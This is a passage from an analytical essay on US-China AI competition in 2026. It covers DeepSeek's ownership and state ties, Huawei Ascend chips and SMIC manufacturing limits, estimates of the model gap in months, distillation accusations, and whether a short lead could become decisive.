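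Market data also supports this. Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly use that month, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But those rankings exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and a cheap model can process a lot of text for very little money. The figures show that developers like Chinese models, but not that China leads the market.

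Beijing does not seem to have planned this openness. Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* says companies probably chose it themselves, to catch up with American rivals and win users quickly. Laboratory leaders gave Graylin a similar account and described Alibaba's decision to keep some models closed as a business matter. This supports Triolo's view that companies lead, but it also means they could abandon openness for commercial reasons. For example, Moonshot may earn nothing when an American firm runs Kimi on its own servers, but it still has to pay for its next model.

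### DeepSeek and its owners

DeepSeek does not appear in the text of Triolo and Schaefer's 2024 survey. The survey covered companies that raised money from technology platforms and venture capitalists, so it could easily have missed DeepSeek, which had raised money from neither. According to Tech.co's *DeepSeek Is Avoiding Investors, Fears Outside Influence*, Liang owned 84 percent of the company and people connected with his hedge fund, High-Flyer, owned the rest. He had begun buying thousands of Nvidia chips as early as 2021.

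When DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, some observers looked for links to the Chinese government. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing* (2025) suggested that government connections could explain the company's rapid progress, and cited Liang's recent meeting with Premier Li Qiang. Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next ‘DeepSeek Event’* noted that DeepSeek's Beijing arm was already one of thirty organizations drafting a plan for national data security standards in 2023. In February 2025, Triolo and Wright spent about twelve minutes on DeepSeek's government connections in a conversation billed as debunking "sketchy" stories about the company.

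The meeting with Li is weak evidence because it took place after DeepSeek released its V3 model in late 2024. DeepSeek's work drafting standards shows that officials knew of the company early, but not that they gave it money or chips. Many private companies help write Chinese standards.

The broader argument in CNAS's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) is harder to answer. It attributes the breakthrough partly to a decade of state money, incentives and partnerships that built the surrounding industry. Triolo and Goodrich had themselves expected the government to matter most in areas such as education, where even companies without grants benefit. MERICS takes a middle position, finding that models and applications receive less direct state support than chips do, but that developers such as DeepSeek benefited from a protected home market.

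DeepSeek's ownership has since changed. Nover's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment* reported that Liang was still turning investors away in early 2025. By July 2026, Triolo said, the company had raised "seven billion" from a variety of sources, though he did not name the currency or the investors. Graylin reported the same month that DeepSeek was now partly state-owned and had no conventional business model, and that its valuation rested on its standing as a national champion and an expectation of state support. He did not say how large the state's stake was or which part of the government held it.

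If Graylin is right, the state bought into a success that private money had already produced. The models that made DeepSeek famous date from when Liang and his associates owned the company, so the stake does not undermine Triolo's account of its rise. But it makes his more recent description of China's laboratories as "all commercial companies" too simple. A laboratory that can count on public money does not need customers in the way Moonshot does, and it may find it harder to refuse officials who ask it to use a particular chip or withhold a model. How much harder depends on the size of the stake and its voting rights.

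DeepSeek may not remain an exception. Graylin found that central and local governments were seeking shares in AI start-ups, and that companies that planned to do business abroad often resisted because state ownership could put off foreign customers. An American firm may not care who owns DeepSeek if it runs the model on its own servers, but it has more reason to care if it buys the service directly, because it then sends its data to DeepSeek.

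## Chips and the distance between Chinese and US models

American companies make much better AI chips than Chinese companies do, but their lead in models has shrunk to months. Triolo recognized the chip lead early, although he did not foresee how much Huawei would achieve despite it. He reported a gap in models of one to two years in 2024, but by July 2026 he was suggesting two or three months. By most measurements, the gap is somewhat larger than that.

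### From "insurmountable" to Huawei

In 2018 Triolo and Goodrich wrote of an "insurmountable foreign lead" in the AI chips then on the market. They meant GPUs, central processors and FPGAs, which engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The only Chinese GPU company with money from the state's main chip fund was developing military chips at least ten years behind the leading products. Chinese FPGAs were also about a decade behind. Triolo and Goodrich saw no serious state effort to close these gaps, since the government was spending mainly on memory and contract manufacturing.

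Some Chinese entrepreneurs and officials hoped to get around the problem with new chips designed only for AI. Triolo and Goodrich thought these were a very long way from commercial use, partly because no leading Chinese equipment maker or internet company was involved. They mentioned Huawei only as a phone maker that had licensed an image-recognition design from the start-up Cambricon.

Triolo and Goodrich underestimated Huawei, whose Ascend chips are the specialized kind they had doubted. According to Chang and colleagues, Huawei released a server chip meant to rival Nvidia's that same year. State spending on manufacturing also mattered more to AI than Triolo and Goodrich expected. SMIC was one of the chip fund's biggest beneficiaries, and Huawei depended on it after losing access to TSMC.

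By June 2024 Triolo and Schaefer thought Huawei would probably be China's long-term source of training hardware. Its Ascend 910B was comparable to Nvidia's A100 on paper, but the consensus in China's industry was that Huawei was "not remotely competitive" in how well its chips and software worked together. Demand was reportedly above a million chips, and SMIC was still struggling to make enough good ones. Chang and colleagues reported that Huawei sold only 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia sold China more than a million H20s.

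The software problem comes from habit as well as quality. Most developers have written their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software layer, and moving to CANN, Huawei's equivalent, means rewriting and retesting them. In 2025 Chang and colleagues found that Huawei's chips crashed often and that a model adapted to one Ascend chip might need significant changes for the next.

Triolo told Differentiated Understanding in July 2026 that the difference was shrinking. Huawei was making CANN more compatible with CUDA, and DeepSeek's engineers were helping to improve it, though he admitted it was hard to say how far the work had got. The models that companies have trained are better evidence. According to Triolo, Zhipu trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Ascend chips, and Meituan, a delivery company, appeared to have built a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. A year earlier, Chang and colleagues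 had judged Huawei's chips especially unsuitable for large training runs. Still, a finished model does not show how many runs failed or how long engineers spent getting the hardware to work.

### Old machines and large chips

SMIC has to make these chips with older equipment. Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon with light, and the most advanced use extreme ultraviolet light. SMIC ordered one from ASML, the Dutch company that makes them, but the Dutch government withdrew the license under American pressure. SMIC has since pushed its older deep-ultraviolet machines to what the industry calls 7 nanometers, and Triolo thinks they might reach 5. At that level the machines work more slowly and produce more faulty chips. Chinese contacts told Graylin and colleagues that a usable Chinese extreme-ultraviolet machine was about five years away.

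Manufacturing defects ruin a larger share of large chips than of small ones. Triolo said that more than 90 percent of SMIC's phone chips worked but that the share was much lower for AI chips, which are bigger and more complicated. In a simple model where fatal defects fall at random, the share of working chips is e^(−DA), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. At an illustrative rate of one defect per ten square centimeters, about 90 percent of one-square-centimeter phone chips would work, compared with 67 percent of pieces of silicon measuring 4 square centimeters and 51 percent of those measuring 6.65. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, used two pieces of about 6.65 square centimeters, and the new Ascend 950 uses two of about 4. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made the pieces smaller because it now depends more on SMIC.

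Memory may be the tighter limit. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, identified high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck in Ascend production. Triolo, however, considers the restrictions on memory somewhat easier to overcome than those on processors, noting that the Chinese manufacturer CXMT is increasing production and that Huawei stockpiled South Korean memory in 2024. But the stockpile is finite, and Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia has 73 times Huawei's supply suggests that CXMT is far from closing the gap.

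Triolo thought SMIC might double its advanced capacity in the second half of 2026. That would give China many more chips without making each one any better.

### Linking thousands of weaker chips

Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting many of them. In training, many chips split the arithmetic in each step, then exchange results before starting the next. A company can make up for slow chips by buying more, provided the connections are fast enough that the chips don't spend their time waiting for results.

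The 910C performs about a third as many of the relevant calculations per second as Nvidia's B200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Ascend AI chip ecosystem scales*. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of them, which gives it roughly the raw computing power of 128 B200s. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* judged it more advanced than Nvidia's rival 72-GPU system on some measures, and credited its networking, optics and software. But Huawei's system needs more than five times as many chips and uses more electricity for the same work. China can tolerate the extra electricity use better than most countries because it has plenty of subsidized power.

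The Atlas 950 SuperPoD takes this much further, with up to 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets. Each chip can address the others' memory as if it were its own. Triolo expects this to help most with "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each piece of text to a few specialized parts of the network and so create heavy traffic between chips.

Clustering works less well for inference. Adding chips lets a company serve more users at once, but each answer still takes as much computing as before, on slower and less efficient hardware. Graylin concluded that clusters were an expensive but workable way to speed up training and did much less to lower the cost per token. Clustering also does nothing to ease shortages. Each Ascend 950 contains two main pieces of silicon, so a full Atlas 950 needs 16,384 working pieces from SMIC, along with memory for every chip. A system with more parts also breaks down more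 often, and a breakdown can interrupt a training run that depends on all the chips keeping pace.

Graylin heard repeatedly at WAIC that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading international ones. He found that Chinese companies still trained their best models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class hardware, which they accessed through partners abroad. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, cites DeepSeek research that found Huawei's 910C had 60 percent of the H100's inference performance. Graylin noted congressional projections that China would make a chip equal to Nvidia's H200 in 2028, about four years after Nvidia began shipping the H200.

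Consistent with this, Triolo expects the first users of the Atlas 950 to be Huawei itself, state-backed cloud companies and telecom operators. He thinks Moonshot will keep training its main models on Nvidia chips if it can get thousands of Blackwells, and will first move lighter work such as inference and fine-tuning to Huawei. Outsiders would learn more about the machine from a switch by Moonshot than from any exhibit, because Moonshot has a choice, which a state telecom company may not have.

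Huawei also says that stacking components closer together, an idea it calls Tao scaling, will let it match a 1.5-nanometer process by 2030. Triolo takes the research seriously but leaves open when it might work at scale.

### How to count a gap in months

When people say China is six months behind in models, they usually mean that its best model has just matched what an American model could do six months earlier. An analyst picks a test, finds the first American model that reached the Chinese model's score, and counts the time between the two releases.

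For example, Triolo and Schaefer rated Zhipu's GLM-4 a GPT-4-level model "by some metrics." OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and Zhipu released GLM-4 on January 16, 2024, so China was ten months behind on those metrics. On a harder test that GLM-4 failed, the lag would have lasted until a better Chinese model was released. Comparing release dates also shows only how long Zhipu took to reach GPT-4, not how long it would need to reach whatever OpenAI had by January 2024.

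The 2024 study reported that Joe Tsai, Alibaba's co-founder, thought Chinese companies were two years behind, and it described a widely perceived gap of one to two years, but it gave no single figure of its own. Triolo and Schaefer called the use of benchmarks "an art, not a science," and warned that developers could game them. They also thought catching up with GPT-3.5 had been relatively easy and that GPT-4 was a much harder target.

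### Two or three months

Triolo gave his lowest estimate of the gap in July 2026, about a week before WAIC, when he asked whether "a two or three month gap" even mattered. He cited GLM-5.2, which he said matched Anthropic's Fable model on some benchmarks and was close to it overall. His estimate was part of a question, so it is a rough judgment.

Others have tried to measure the gap more exactly. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) gave an overall estimate, and PolitiFact's *Trump says the US leads China by a lot in AI* collected several, including one from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The UK's AI Security Institute compared particular models, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max*.

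| Date | Source | What the estimate covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Joe Tsai, in Triolo and Schaefer | Chinese AI companies | 2 years |
| May 2025 | Recorded Future | Chinese models | 3 to 6 months |
| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, in PolitiFact | Chinese models | 6 months |
| 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | Triolo, in Differentiated Understanding | Leading Chinese models | 2 or 3 months |

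The British study is the fairest test of Triolo's figure because it includes GLM-5.2, the model he cited. It suggests he was a few months too optimistic about China. His estimate of two or three months is also shorter than any gap in Epoch AI's general index, where the gap since 2023 has ranged from four to 14 months and averaged seven.

Timing explains some of the difference between estimates, since the gap grows by a day every day until a Chinese laboratory releases a better model, and then drops. The British study covered only open-weight models, so it would exclude a stronger Chinese model whose developer kept it closed.

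Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, after Triolo had given his estimate. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model yet. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose the tests, and the count ignores how large the wins were, but early outside assessments were similar. The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reported that they put K3 level with Opus 4.8 and behind the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. K3 came close to disproving SemiAnalysis's claim, published a week before the announcement, that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier."

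Triolo and Sacks discussed K3 with Kuo on the Sinica Podcast after the conference. The episode summary described K3 as the fourth arguably frontier-class Chinese release in a month. Four releases are better evidence for Triolo's view than one, because luck or a favorable choice of benchmarks is less likely to explain them all. Triolo did not treat K3 as a victory for Chinese hardware in his account of WAIC, though he expected extra inference capacity to help Moonshot sell it.

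### What the scores leave out

Public scores cover only released models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it, so comparing release dates hid much of its lead. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were already building GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, which might restore some distance. American laboratories may again have much better models that they haven't released, but Chinese laboratories also have unreleased models, and nobody outside can compare the two.

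The scores also do not show where a model's abilities came from. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of distillation on an industrial scale, with millions of exchanges. The White House accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Fable 5 to build K3, according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*.

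If the White House is right, K3 owes some of its score to Anthropic's models. The score would then exaggerate how fast Moonshot could progress alone, though K3 is just as useful to customers either way. A laboratory that learns mainly from a rival's answers will also find it hard to overtake that rival, and American companies could widen the gap by getting better at blocking such use. Triolo's estimate of two or three months doesn't show how much of the catching up depends on access to American models, which is a serious omission if the aim is to predict where China will be in two years.

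### Whether a short lead matters

Triolo thinks a lead of a few months matters less than Washington believes, because most users do not need the best model. That is plainly true of a lot of office work. A company that sorts invoices or answers routine customer questions gains little from a model that is slightly better at mathematics. But most businesses have not acted on this so far. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reported that in July 2026, 6.1 percent of businesses that buy AI paid for services that offer open and Chinese models, up from 4.5 percent in January.

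The argument that a model is "good enough" is weaker where people compete directly. An attacker with the best model may find a flaw in a bank's software that the bank's own model missed, even if the bank's model is nearly as good. A gap of six months would give defenders time to find and repair flaws before anyone could download a model with similar skills, but the gap may be shorter. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* noted after K3 that many people had expected China to need months, or more than a year, to match Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed governments. It said a Chinese equivalent now "might be around the corner."

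The larger disagreement is about whether a small lead could become permanent. Triolo says Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks it could and wants democracies to win in AI so that they can force regime change in China. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use even a temporary advantage to gain military superiority, and share the benefits of AI with countries that joined, until its adversaries found it better to accept the same terms. He did not call for overthrowing any government, but he hoped for a lasting version of 1991, when the Soviet Union collapsed, so Triolo's reading has some basis.

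Amodei made the case for a decisive lead more directly in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He argued that if China failed to obtain millions of advanced chips, a temporary lead might become durable, because AI systems would eventually help to build smarter ones.

Triolo expects gradual progress and rejects the idea that one country will suddenly have overwhelming power. Yet he also told Differentiated Understanding that models were already improving the systems around them without human intervention, and that this worried researchers in the leading laboratories. The two positions are hard to reconcile, because gradual improvement can still compound. Suppose a model's ability, on some scale, doubles every six months. A model three months ahead is then about 40 percent more capable than its rival. If AI research speeds up until ability doubles every month, the same lead makes it eight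 times as capable.

This does not prove Amodei right, because Chinese laboratories could also use their own near-frontier models to speed up research, and ideas spread quickly between the two countries. If such research needs little computing, Chinese laboratories could keep pace and Triolo's relaxed view of the gap would hold up. If it needs millions of chips, the American lead in hardware would matter far more than the few months between models. Chinese laboratories have little computing to spare. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because customers had used up its capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.
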